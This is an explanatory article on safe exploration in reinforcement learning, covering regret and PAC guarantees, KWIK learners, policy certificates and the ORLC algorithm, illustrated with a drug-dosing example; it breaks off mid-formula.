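# Safe exploration and accountability in reinforcement learning: knowing how good a policy is before it acts

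## What can go wrong while a system learns by trial and error?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to make a series of decisions by acting, observing what happens and receiving a numerical reward. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and train large language models. Because the system learns by trial and error, its errors can cause real harm when it learns outside a simulator. Safe exploration is the study of how to let such a system try unfamiliar actions while keeping harm within a stated limit throughout learning. Accountability is the narrower requirement that, before the system acts, its algorithm should output a statement of how good its current way of acting is.

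### A dosing problem

Drug dosing is a good example because each dose changes the patient's condition before the next one. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* (De Carlo, Tosca and Magni, 2025) works through a full example, the dosing of givinostat for polycythemia vera. In this chronic blood cancer, the bone marrow makes too many blood cells, and givinostat lowers the counts. Too low a dose leaves the disease untreated, and too high a dose leaves the patient short of platelets and white cells.

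A state describes the situation when a decision is made. Here it combines the patient's platelet count (four bands), white-cell count (four bands), hematocrit, which is the share of blood volume that red cells take up (two bands), and the last dose. There are 487 possible states. An action is the choice of a dose for the next 28-day cycle, from seven levels between 50 and 200 mg a day. After the first cycle, the dose normally changes by at most one level. The reward is a score for the cycle. It is zero if platelets or white cells fall to a severely toxic level. Otherwise it rises as the three measurements approach their target ranges and stay there, up to a maximum of 66 points. An episode is one complete run of the task, here the treatment of one patient.

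Mathematicians call this structure a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the version with episodes by five components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a number of steps H in each episode, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward and transition probability may differ from step to step. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. This is partly why the givinostat state includes the last dose, which determines which doses the system may choose next. The assumption is still a simplification, because platelet counts of 160 and 390 billion per litre fall in the same band, and two patients with those counts may well respond differently to the same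 dose.

A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its action in each situation. For givinostat it amounts to a table with 487 rows and a dose in each. The return of a policy π is the expected sum of the rewards it earns in an episode:

ρ(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

The E stands for an average over all random outcomes, such as how a particular patient's marrow responds. The return is therefore a property of the policy, and any one patient's score can be well above or below it.

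### Why learning requires risk

Reinforcement learning is for cases where P is unknown and can be learned only from experience. If P were known, there would be nothing to learn, because a computer could find the best action in every state by working backwards from the last step of the episode.

A learner needs exploration, which means taking some actions partly to learn their effects. Chen and colleagues explain that a learner that always does what looks best on present evidence may never visit parts of the problem that it understands poorly and that might be better. For example, a learner could re-estimate P after each patient and treat the next one with the best policy for that estimate. It would then never give a third patient a dose that happened to go badly in the first two who received it.

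How much exploration, and of what? Most of the theory answers with a principle called optimism, and a small invented case shows how it works. Suppose that each patient receives a single dose and that the result is a score between 0 and 1. Fifty patients have received 100 mg and averaged 0.60. Five have received 150 mg and averaged 0.45. Neither average is the true mean, so the learner computes a confidence interval around each one, a range that contains the true mean with a chosen probability 1 − δ. The number δ is the failure probability. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the interval for n patients as

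observed average ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With δ = 0.05, the margin for 100 mg is 0.19, so its true mean plausibly lies between 0.41 and 0.79. The margin for 150 mg is 0.61, so its true mean could plausibly lie anywhere on the scale from 0 to 1.

An optimistic learner chooses the action whose range of plausible values has the highest upper end, so the next patient gets 150 mg, the dose with the worse record. If that dose's average stays at 0.45, eleven patients in a row will get it before its upper end drops below 0.79 and the learner returns to 100 mg. Real algorithms compute many intervals at once and need a smaller δ for each, which widens the margins and tends to prolong such runs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) argues for the method on the grounds that an action has a high upper end either because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are reasons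 to try it.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that, as long as the intervals hold, an optimistic choice is never worse than the best one by more than the width of its own interval. This is because the best action's true value is no higher than the upper end of its interval, which is no higher than the upper end of the chosen action's interval, and the chosen action's true value is at least its lower end. But for the first of those eleven patients, the interval covers the entire scale, so the guarantee doesn't limit how bad the choice could be.

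The same thing happens in problems with many steps. UCB-VI, a well-known optimistic algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse, starts by giving every combination of state, action and step the highest value that any episode could earn, so it treats an untried dose as perfect until it has evidence about it. After each episode, it recomputes these values from the data and adds a bonus that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries.

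Performance in reinforcement learning does not rise steadily with data, mainly because the learner may have to do worse for a while in order to improve. In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with correct answers attached (scans with a diagnosis, say), more examples usually mean better predictions, though *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects exceptions. The supervised learner does not need to give worse answers first, and its wrong guess about an old scan harms nobody. A reinforcement learner has to act to get its data, and *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) notes that sharp drops in performance are common when it starts on a new part of the state space.

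*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes of drops in performance besides deliberate exploration. Each policy generates the data used to train the next one, so a bad update also spoils the data that follows. Many algorithms also update estimates from other estimates, which spreads errors. Methods that keep each new policy close to the previous one reduce the drops but do not eliminate them. Published graphs tend to hide the drops because they average over many training runs, whereas a hospital training such a system would experience a single run. *For SALE* (2023) compares the usual smooth curve for one popular algorithm with the curve of a single run, and finds large drops between nearby evaluations even in the last million of five million training steps.

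### Three kinds of harm

A drop in performance can mean quite different things for the patient.

The mildest problem is low return, which means the policy performs worse than it could. Patients' blood counts take some extra months to reach their targets, and a better policy eventually makes up for the loss, at least for later patients.

The system can also break a safety constraint, a limit it should respect whatever its average results. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes safe exploration as respecting such constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. Return is a poor guide to whether a system does this. Under the givinostat rewards, a policy that earns 60 points in each of eleven treatment cycles, then causes severe toxicity and earns zero in the twelfth, totals 660. A gentler policy that earns 50 points in all twelve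 cycles totals 600. The toxic policy has the higher return because the reward function treats severe toxicity as one lost cycle, which points from the other cycles can offset. The designer could subtract a large penalty instead of awarding zero, but would then have to choose its size, and a large enough benefit would outweigh any finite penalty.

The worst outcome is irreversible harm, such as a patient dying of a bleed. In a Markov decision process, such a state is called a trap, because no later action can recover the lost value. The usual proof that a learner does well in the long run needs an assumption that rules out traps, for example that each episode starts afresh with a new patient. That assumption protects the learner's average performance, but it doesn't help the patient who has already been harmed.

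De Carlo and colleagues avoided all three harms by training the system on simulated patients, where harmful doses would hurt no one. In simulated trials, the system's general protocol brought 77 percent of patients to a complete blood response, compared with 83 percent for the protocol that clinicians had designed and 93 percent for versions of the system trained separately for each patient. These figures are only as reliable as the simulator. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 173 studies on the timing of medication in *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* and concluded that many of the methods still need rigorous clinical validation.

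### What the user cannot see

Suppose that a hospital does let a system learn on real patients, under supervision. The supervisor would like to know how far the current policy falls short. For episode k the answer is the optimality gap, the best achievable return minus the return of the policy in use:

Δₖ = ρ* − ρ(πₖ)

Neither term on the right can be observed. The best return ρ* belongs to a policy that nobody has found yet. The current policy's return is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the treatment, and the hospital sees only one. When that treatment ends, the supervisor learns its total return, but a low total may be due to a bad policy, bad luck or a patient whom no policy could have helped much.

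More data would show how good a policy is if the policy stayed fixed. By Hoeffding's inequality, if returns range from 0 to 1, estimating the return of one fixed policy to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes 185 patients. But a learning system may change its policy after every patient. Researchers can avoid this problem in simulation. Echevarrieta and colleagues, for example, ran every policy from 500 fixed starting states to measure how performance rose and fell. A clinic cannot treat 500 patients to test each policy before using it on the next patient.

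Dann and colleagues called this problem a lack of accountability. They wrote that existing algorithms give little information about the quality of their current policy before executing it, which limits their use in high-stakes settings such as healthcare. The theoretical guarantees of the time did not solve this, because they covered many episodes together. According to an account of the paper by the Stanford AI Lab, such guarantees limit how often an algorithm performs badly but do not reveal when. For example, a doctor who knows that at most 50 of the next 1,000 patients will receive clearly inferior treatment still does not know which ones. Dann and colleagues proposed that the algorithm output a bound on its policy's quality before each episode, called a policy certificate, so that a person can step in when the bound is not good enough. They were thinking particularly of unusual patients,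 since a system may have learned to treat common cases well and still have almost no experience relevant to the current patient.

Dann and colleagues use "accountability" for something that happens before the action and concerns only the algorithm's output. In law and public administration, the word generally means that somebody has to answer for a harm after it has happened, by explaining it, paying for it or losing a licence. A hospital with valid certificates could still be liable for how it used them, and a certificate does not settle whether the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer should pay.

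### Safe exploration as a research problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and calls it arguably the most studied of the five. The problem is how to ensure that exploratory actions do not lead to "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

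Amodei and colleagues criticized the standard exploration methods for making no attempt to avoid danger, and that criticism still applies. Some of these methods pick actions at random, and others view untried actions optimistically. The researchers suspected that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because a bad plan carried out consistently can do more damage than scattered random moves. Engineers often hard-coded protection, for instance by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, which is hardly true of a power grid. Simulation also helps, but the researchers expected that some exploration in the real world would always be necessary.

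Under their definition, harm is unacceptable when it outweighs the value of what the system learns. This trade-off is sensible for a robot with one owner. In the dosing problem, however, the patient who takes the untried dose bears the harm, while later patients get most of the benefit, so a net benefit does not justify the risk to that patient. This is a reason to prefer a limit fixed in advance, and much of the later work sets one.

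That work offers four main responses. The algorithm can certify its next policy by computing bounds on the return or optimality gap before the policy runs. Designers can estimate a new policy's return from data collected while running another policy. They can replace the trusted policy only if the new one is very unlikely to be worse by more than a small margin. Or they can constrain the actions themselves, with the hard limits and cost budgets that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds to reward maximisation.

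## How can an algorithm state the quality of its next policy?

Theorists had been proving guarantees for reinforcement learning algorithms for two decades when Dann and colleagues proposed policy certificates. Those guarantees limit either the total size or the number of an algorithm's errors over many episodes.

### Guarantees that cover many episodes

The most common measure is regret, the sum of the optimality gaps over the first T episodes:

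R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

A regret bound is a formula that gives an upper limit on the regret R(T), usually with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose that each episode treats one patient, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the bound is 200 for 10,000 episodes. The average loss is then at most 0.02 per patient. The algorithm could lose 0.02 on every patient, or it could treat 9,800 patients perfectly and fail completely with the other 200. Regret is the same in both cases, and the bound does not show when the 200 failures would occur.

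An algorithm with an optimal regret bound can still make serious mistakes late. Worst-case regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the total that the bound permits never stops rising. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) points out that such an algorithm could therefore give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment, as long as those patients become rarer over time. Many optimistic algorithms do keep returning to bad actions. Their exploration bonus is proportional to √(log T / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action in a given state. While the algorithm leaves an action alone, n stays the same and log T grows, until the bonus is large enough to prompt another try.

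A PAC bound (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") counts bad episodes instead of adding up losses. The user fixes a tolerance ε, and the bound limits N_ε, the number of episodes in which the optimality gap exceeds ε:

P( N_ε > F(ε, δ) ) ≤ δ

Here F is a formula that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the problem. If F comes to 500 for ε = 0.1, then with probability 1 − δ at most 500 patients will ever get a policy that is more than 0.1 worse than the best. A regret bound offers no such permanent limit. But losses within the tolerance do not count, so a PAC algorithm may lose ε/2 in every episode. Many do, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. Some papers, including *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), use a different definition, in which the algorithm must deliver a policy within ε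 of the best after a set number of episodes and its performance before then does not matter.

No algorithm can combine a finite PAC bound for small ε with slowly growing regret on average over all possible runs. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill prove this using an example with two treatments. A finite PAC bound means that the algorithm must at some point stop trying the treatment that looks worse. If that treatment is actually better but had an unlucky start, the algorithm may drop it forever and lose the same amount on every later patient. An algorithm that makes only finitely many mistakes must therefore accept a small chance of settling on the wrong treatment for good, and the failure probability δ covers this chance.

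Uniform-PAC, which the same paper introduced, requires the PAC bound to hold for every tolerance at once:

P( N_ε > F(ε, δ) for some ε > 0 ) ≤ δ

If an algorithm satisfies this guarantee, then with probability at least 1 − δ its optimality gap goes to zero, and if F is about C/ε², its regret is at most about √(C·T). The main technical change is in the confidence intervals. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill used intervals that hold at all times simultaneously and whose width shrinks like √(ln ln n / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried an action. The bonus for an action now depends only on n, so it no longer grows while the action goes untried. The ln ln n factor widens the intervals only slightly, since it is just 2.6 after a million tries. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) extended the guarantee to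 problems where a few numerical features replace a table of states, and *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to a broader family of models.

Even so, a Uniform-PAC algorithm can run a very bad policy at some late episode. The hospital with a limit of 500 bad episodes also cannot count how many have occurred, because it never observes the optimality gap. After 9,000 patients, it does not know whether the bad episodes are over or 400 are still to come.

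### An algorithm that can answer "I don't know"

The closest precursor to the policy certificate comes from supervised learning. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined the KWIK learner, which receives inputs one at a time and answers each with either a prediction or "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in a run must be within ε of the truth. After each "I don't know", the learner observes an outcome, which may be noisy. The number of these answers must stay below a bound B(ε, δ).

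A navigation example shows why this helps with exploration. An agent can take three routes to a goal, and the cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features with unknown weights. On its first trip, the agent takes the middle route, which has a total cost of 13. Ordinary regression can find weights that fit this trip perfectly and predict a cost of 14 for each of the other routes. The agent would then keep taking the middle route and never discover that the top route has a cost of 12. A KWIK learner would detect that its data do not determine the cost of one stretch of the top route and output "I don't know" for it, which would lead the agent to try that stretch.

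The KWIK guarantee holds whatever order the inputs arrive in, even if an adversary picks them. Reinforcement learning needs this, because the learner's own actions affect which situations it meets next. For the simplest noisy problem, estimating the probability that a coin lands heads, the bound is

B(ε, δ) = ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this comes to 185, as it did for estimating the return of one fixed policy.

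A KWIK answer comes before the action and concerns one particular case, unlike the bounds on regret or mistakes. But it is only a yes or no relative to a tolerance that someone chose in advance. A doctor who reads "I don't know" cannot tell whether the loss might be slightly above 0.1 or close to 1.

### What a certificate contains

A policy certificate gives numbers instead of a yes or no. Before episode k, the algorithm sees any background information about the patient, then outputs its policy πₖ and two certificates. The return certificate is an interval Iₖ that should contain the policy's return ρ(πₖ). The optimality certificate is a number εₖ that the optimality gap Δₖ should not exceed.

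A hospital with a minimum standard of care needs the lower end of the return certificate to check that a policy meets it. But if the patient is very ill, even the best policy may have a low return, and then only the optimality certificate can show that treating the patient differently would gain little. Both certificates concern the policy's expected result. Dann and colleagues leave certificates for the risk of an unusually bad outcome to future work.

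They call their formal requirement an IPOC bound, short for "individual policy certificates". It has a condition on truth and a condition on size. The condition on truth is validity. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every episode,

ρ(πₖ) ∈ Iₖ and Δₖ ≤ εₖ

The failure probability δ covers the entire run, so with δ = 0.05 there is at most a 5 percent chance that even one certificate is false. This is a much stronger guarantee than saying that 5 percent of certificates may be false.

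Validity is worthless alone. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm could output the interval from 0 to 1 and an optimality certificate of 1 before every episode. It would never be wrong, and nobody would learn anything from it. The IPOC bound therefore also limits the size of the certificates, in one of two ways. In the cumulative version, the sum of the optimality certificates stays below a formula for every T:

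ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ F(T, δ)

In the mistake version, for every tolerance ε, at most F(ε, δ) episodes have a certificate above ε. (The length of the return certificate may never exceed εₖ, so the same limits apply to it.)

A valid certificate is at least as large as the optimality gap, so certificates can shrink only if the policy improves. Describing a bad policy more accurately is therefore not enough to meet these conditions. The conditions also imply the older guarantees. Since Δₖ ≤ εₖ in every episode, the sum of the gaps is at most the sum of the certificates, so the cumulative version implies a regret bound. Likewise, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is at most the number with a certificate above ε, so the mistake version implies a Uniform-PAC bound.

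If the earlier figure of 200 over 10,000 episodes now limits the sum of the certificates, the algorithm may still fail completely with 200 patients, but it must output a certificate of 1 before treating each of them. With that limit, fewer than 2,000 certificates can exceed 0.1. A doctor who reviewed every case with a certificate above 0.1 would see less than a fifth of the patients, and the policy for each of the others would be within 0.1 of the best.

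Certificates also let the user stop once a policy is good enough. Under the mistake version, at most F(ε, δ) certificates exceed ε, so at least one of the first F(ε, δ) + 1 must be ε or smaller. If all patients are alike at the start, the hospital can keep the policy that came with that certificate and end the experiment. A Uniform-PAC algorithm would also have run a good policy by then, but the hospital could not identify it.

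The mistake version is stronger than the cumulative one. An algorithm could output a certificate of 1 in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and a certificate of 0 in all others. The sum after T episodes would be at most √T, which is an excellent cumulative bound, but the algorithm would never stop outputting large certificates.

### A choice between two actions

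Suppose that each patient receives one treatment, A or B, with a result between 0 and 1. A has had 100 trials with a mean of 0.60, and B has had 10 trials with a mean of 0.50. The overall failure probability is 0.05. Since there are two intervals, each gets half of it, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin

√( ln(2/0.025) / 2n )

This is 0.15 for A and 0.47 for B.

| | Trials | Mean | Interval |
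|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.97 |

An optimistic learner compares the upper ends of the intervals and picks B. Its return certificate is B's interval, 0.03 to 0.97. Its optimality certificate is 0.94, because the best treatment could be worth as much as 0.97 and B as little as 0.03. The certificate is this wide because B has had few trials, which is also why the learner picked it. B may well be the better treatment despite the wide certificate.

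If the doctor overrules the learner and gives A, the familiar treatment, the return is at least 0.45, which is a good lower limit. But the optimality certificate for A would still be poor, at 0.52 (the difference between 0.97 and 0.45), because B might still be far better.

If B's mean stays at 0.50, the learner gives B to 26 more patients before the upper end of B's interval drops below the upper end of A's. The optimality certificate falls from 0.94 to 0.50 over those 26 episodes, then drops to 0.30 as soon as the learner goes back to A. A supervisor who saw only these numbers could tell where the experimental phase ended.

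Steier advises users to deploy a policy only when its certificate is below their tolerance, and otherwise to collect more data. In this example, only data from patients who receive B would narrow B's interval, so a rule that always withheld policies with wide certificates would leave it at 0.03 to 0.97 forever.

The intervals in this example are slightly too narrow. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of trials fixed in advance, but this learner recomputes its intervals after each patient and has a new chance to be wrong each time. A valid algorithm needs somewhat wider intervals that hold at all times simultaneously, like those in the Uniform-PAC work.

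### The ORLC algorithm

When a problem has many steps and states, an algorithm cannot look up a policy's return in one row of a table. Dann and colleagues designed ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates") for problems with finite numbers of states (S) and actions (A), episodes of H steps, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The transition probabilities are unknown but stay the same from step to step. The user supplies only the failure probability δ.

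Before each episode, ORLC updates an empirical model from everything it has observed. For each state s and action a, it records the number of tries n, the average reward r̂, and how often each next state followed. If 20 patients in some state received 100 mg and 15 of them then had normal platelets, the estimated probability P̂ of that change is 0.75.

It then plans backwards from the last step to the first. A standard planner would compute one value for each state and action, the expected reward from there to the end. ORLC computes an upper value U and a lower value L:

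Uₕ(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Uₕ₊₁(s′) + ψₕ(s, a)

Lₕ(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Lₕ₊₁(s′) − ψₕ(s, a)

The sums run over all possible next states s′. The margin ψ allows for errors in the model and is large for actions the algorithm has rarely tried. The upper and lower values are both zero after the last step, and ORLC limits them to the range of possible rewards. In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest upper value, and that action's upper and lower values become the state's values.

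Here is an invented treatment with two cycles. For the last cycle, the values are 0.7 and 0.9 if the patient has normal platelets, and 0.1 and 0.8 if platelets are low, a state with little data. For the first cycle, the chosen dose has an average reward of 0.6, a margin of 0.1 and an estimated 90 percent chance of leading to normal platelets. This gives

U = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.59

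L = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.14

The certificate is the interval from 1.14 to 1.59, on a scale from 0 to 2. The algorithm has little data on patients with low platelets, but this adds only 0.07 to the interval's length of 0.45, because few patients would develop low platelets. If the dose caused low platelets half the time, it would add 0.35. A certificate is therefore wide when the policy is likely to lead to situations on which the algorithm has little data, while gaps in the data on unlikely situations widen it only slightly.

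When the margins are large enough, the values at the starting state s₁ satisfy

L₁(s₁) ≤ ρ(πₖ) ≤ ρ* ≤ U₁(s₁)

One interval thus contains both the current policy's return and the best achievable return, so its length is at least the optimality gap. ORLC outputs this interval as its return certificate and its length as its optimality certificate. Then it runs the policy for one episode, adds the results to its data and starts again.

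The upper end takes no extra computation, according to the Stanford AI Lab account, because an optimistic algorithm already needs it to choose its actions. The lower end takes a second round of the same arithmetic. For the givinostat problem, with 487 states, seven doses and, say, twelve cycles, the two rounds together take about 40 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

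The same pair of values also works when the system does not fully control its actions. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) considers a system in which a harmful action replaces the chosen one with some fixed probability. Its algorithm trains in simulation, uses the upper values to look for a good policy and the lower values for the most damaging interference, and outputs certificates for the result.

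### Judging a policy on the data that produced it

The lower end is harder to prove correct because it has to stay below the value of the current policy, which the algorithm chose for looking good on the same data. The upper end has to exceed the value of the best policy, which doesn't depend on the data the algorithm collects.

Judging a treatment by the same data used to choose it can overstate its success rate. Suppose 100 treatments each succeed half the time, and each is tried ten times. The chance that at least one succeeds nine or more times is about two in three. In that case, an analyst who picked the treatment with the best record and judged it by that record would estimate its success rate at 90 percent or more. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected, has the same problem. Dann and colleagues note that its methods give little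 or no guarantee when the policy was computed from the data used to evaluate it.

With 100 treatments, the analyst can simply compute intervals that hold for all 100 at once. A problem with many steps has an astronomically large number of possible policies, so a common approach is to bound the total error in the estimated transition probabilities instead. This bound covers every possible policy, so it holds however the algorithm chose this one. However, it widens the margins by a factor of about √S, which is 22 for the givinostat problem.

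ORLC avoids most of this extra margin by comparing the current policy with a fixed target. It first bounds the error that the estimated transition probabilities would cause if the patient received the best possible treatment from the next step on. The value of that treatment does not depend on the data, so the narrow kind of interval applies. The algorithm must then subtract a correction for how far its own policy falls short of the best one. That shortfall is unknown, but it is at most U − L at the next step, which the algorithm has already computed. The correction shrinks as the policy improves. The margin still depends on the number of states, but only through a term that shrinks quickly as data accumulate.

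Dann and colleagues also found that the lower values make the algorithm learn faster. Smaller valid margins mean fewer returns to inferior actions. The margin in ORLC is

ψ = (1 + √12 · σ) · φ(n) + 45 · S · H² · φ(n)² + (1/H) · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · (U(s′) − L(s′))

where φ(n) shrinks roughly like 1/√n, and σ is the standard deviation of the upper value across the possible next states. The role of σ is intuitive. If all the states that a dose might lead to are about equally good, it hardly matters that the algorithm has their probabilities slightly wrong.

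Strictly, σ should measure the spread of the true best values. Since these are unknown, an algorithm has to use its upper values and add a correction for their possible error. Without lower values, that correction needs an elaborate theoretical argument. For a version of UCB-VI, this argument adds a term to the regret bound that becomes the largest when episodes are long. ORLC can instead use the difference U − L, which is at least as large as the error and can be computed from the algorithm's own data. ORLC therefore uses the same bounds to show the user how bad the policy might be and to determine how much more it needs to explore.

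### How many episodes it takes

The main theorem is a mistake bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate is valid and, for every tolerance ε, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of the order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

times ln(1/δ) and further logarithmic factors. It follows that ORLC also has a Uniform-PAC bound of this order and a regret bound of order √(SAH²T) + S²AH³.

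Dann and Brunskill (2015) proved in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that any algorithm with a PAC guarantee needs on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes on some problems. Their hard problem sends each patient at random to one of many states. The action taken there leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Nearly all actions have an even chance of leading to the good state, but in each of the initial states one unknown action may do slightly better.

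A rough calculation explains the size of the bound. About H rewards depend on the choice of action, so a difference of ε in the return corresponds to a difference of ε/H in the chance of success. Detecting a difference that small takes around (H/ε)² trials. The algorithm needs this many trials for each of A actions in most of the S states, and each episode provides only one trial. The same limit applies to algorithms that issue certificates, because a valid certificate below ε identifies a policy within ε of the best.

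ORLC was the first algorithm with a PAC bound whose 1/ε² term matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm in the 2015 paper needed on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. The one that Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill published in 2017 needed on the order of SAH⁴/ε², but it also handles transition probabilities that change from step to step.

The bound matches the known limit only for very small tolerances, because the S²AH³/ε term is the larger one unless ε is below about 1/(SH). For the givinostat problem with twelve cycles, that threshold is 0.00017, on a return that can be as high as 12. No doctor would need such precision, and at any practical tolerance the bound is well above the known limit.

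Later work showed that PAC and regret guarantees do not need the additional term. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the setting where transition probabilities may change from step to step, which raises the minimum number of episodes to order SAH³/ε². They proved that a modified version of an existing optimistic algorithm achieves this order for every tolerance. They list a bound of SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε for ORLC in the same setting. Unlike ORLC, their algorithm does not output certificates.

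ORLC also assumes that all episodes start alike, which is not true of real patients. Dann and colleagues designed a second algorithm, ORLC-SI, that uses background information about each patient, such as age or earlier treatments. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on this information and estimates the relationship by least squares, so data from one patient also help with similar ones. Its certificates satisfy only the cumulative version of the IPOC bound. The margin contains a term that grows with the total amount of data, so the interval for a rare kind of patient can widen again while the algorithm is treating common ones. Large certificates may therefore keep appearing indefinitely, though less and less often. The researchers thought a warning would be most useful for these rare patients.

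### Ruling out late mistakes

A certificate can show that a policy is bad without preventing the algorithm from using it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, propose a guarantee that limits in advance how bad each policy can be. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the optimality gap in every episode t stays below a known function of t. The best possible rate for that function is about 1/√t. With the same probability, a patient who arrives late is therefore protected from a very poor policy, whatever happened before.

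Many algorithms for one-step problems can do this by elimination. They keep trying the actions that might still be best, and permanently drop an action once the upper end of its confidence interval falls below the lower end of another's. Optimistic algorithms cannot reach the 1/√t rate. Those with the usual log T bonus never stop returning to bad actions, so they have no guarantee of this kind. Liu and colleagues also analysed a refined version with a ln ln n bonus and found cases where the loss at some late episode is of order 1/t^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that is a loss of 0.1 at episode 10,000, compared with 0.01 for elimination. ORLC is optimistic and uses a similar bonus, so it probably shares this weakness, although its certificate, if valid, would still be at least as large as the loss.

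However, Liu and colleagues note that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret for early patients, because elimination keeps spreading patients over all the surviving treatments. A hospital that expects to treat only a few hundred patients might well do better with optimism and certificates.

For problems with many steps, computation is also an obstacle. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves the 1/√t rate, but it starts from a list of every possible policy and eliminates the bad ones. With 487 states, twelve cycles and seven doses to choose from each time, the number of policies on that list has 4,939 digits.

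## How informative are these certificates?

A certificate can be valid but too large to be useful. The bound on how many large certificates an algorithm outputs leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it cannot show whether the certificates are small enough in practice. Dann and colleagues therefore tested their algorithms in simulation, where researchers can compute the true optimality gap and compare it with the certificate.

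### Alarms in simulation

The main experiment used ORLC-SI, the algorithm that uses background information, or context. The researchers generated a random problem with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps per episode. Ten numbers described the context of each episode, and the rewards depended linearly on them. For the first two million episodes, four of the ten numbers were nearly always close to zero. For the next two million, they were as large as the other six. Dann and colleagues compare this change to a regional outage that suddenly brings a different kind of caller to a call centre.

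When the contexts changed, the optimality gap and the certificates both jumped. Over the whole run, the correlation between the certificates and the true gaps was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

This correlation is a good result for detecting a sudden drop in performance, but it doesn't show that the certificates were close to the gaps. The correlation would be exactly 1 even if every certificate were ten times the gap. Both quantities also tend to fall as data accumulate, which would produce some correlation even if nothing else affected the certificates.

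A second experiment is more informative about the size of the certificates. Each episode was a single choice among 40 actions, again with a context of ten numbers, a few of which were rarely large. ORLC-SI ran for eight million episodes, but the researchers changed the context and the policy only every thousand episodes to save computing time. The correlation between the certificates and how far the policy actually fell short of the best was 0.88. The researchers then imagined a user who needs to intervene whenever the policy is more than 0.2 worse than the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy was that bad in just over 42 percent of the cases with a certificate above 0.2.

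A user who intervened whenever the certificate exceeded 0.2 would therefore do so needlessly in almost 58 percent of cases. As long as the certificates were valid, the user would not miss any policy more than 0.2 worse than the best, because its certificate would also exceed 0.2. Intervening only above 0.3 would reduce false alarms, but the user would miss any bad policy with a certificate between 0.2 and 0.3.

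Whether this many false alarms is tolerable depends on how often the alarm goes off, which Dann and colleagues do not report. If one certificate in a hundred exceeded 0.2, a hospital with 1,000 patients would have ten alarms, about six false. If half the certificates exceeded 0.2, it would have 500 alarms, about 290 false.

A third experiment suggests that a simpler warning, such as one that goes off when a patient looks unlike earlier patients, couldn't replace the certificates. ORLC repeatedly chose among 100 actions with no context, so every episode looked the same. Its performance still dropped now and then, when it retried a poor action to confirm that it was poor. The certificates rose with these drops, whereas a measure of how familiar the situation is would have stayed constant.

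All these problems were artificial. In the experiments with contexts, the rewards were linear, as ORLC-SI assumes. The results therefore show how loose the certificates are when the assumptions hold, but not what happens when the assumptions fail.

### How loose the simple formula is

ORLC's main formula is much looser than these results might suggest. Take a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, five steps and a failure probability of 0.05. The return can be at most 5. The margin that ORLC adds to its upper values and subtracts from its lower values includes the correction term 45 · S · H² · φ(n)², where

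φ(n)² = (0.52 / n) · ( 1.4 · ln ln n + ln( 26 · S · A · (H + 1 + S) / δ ) )

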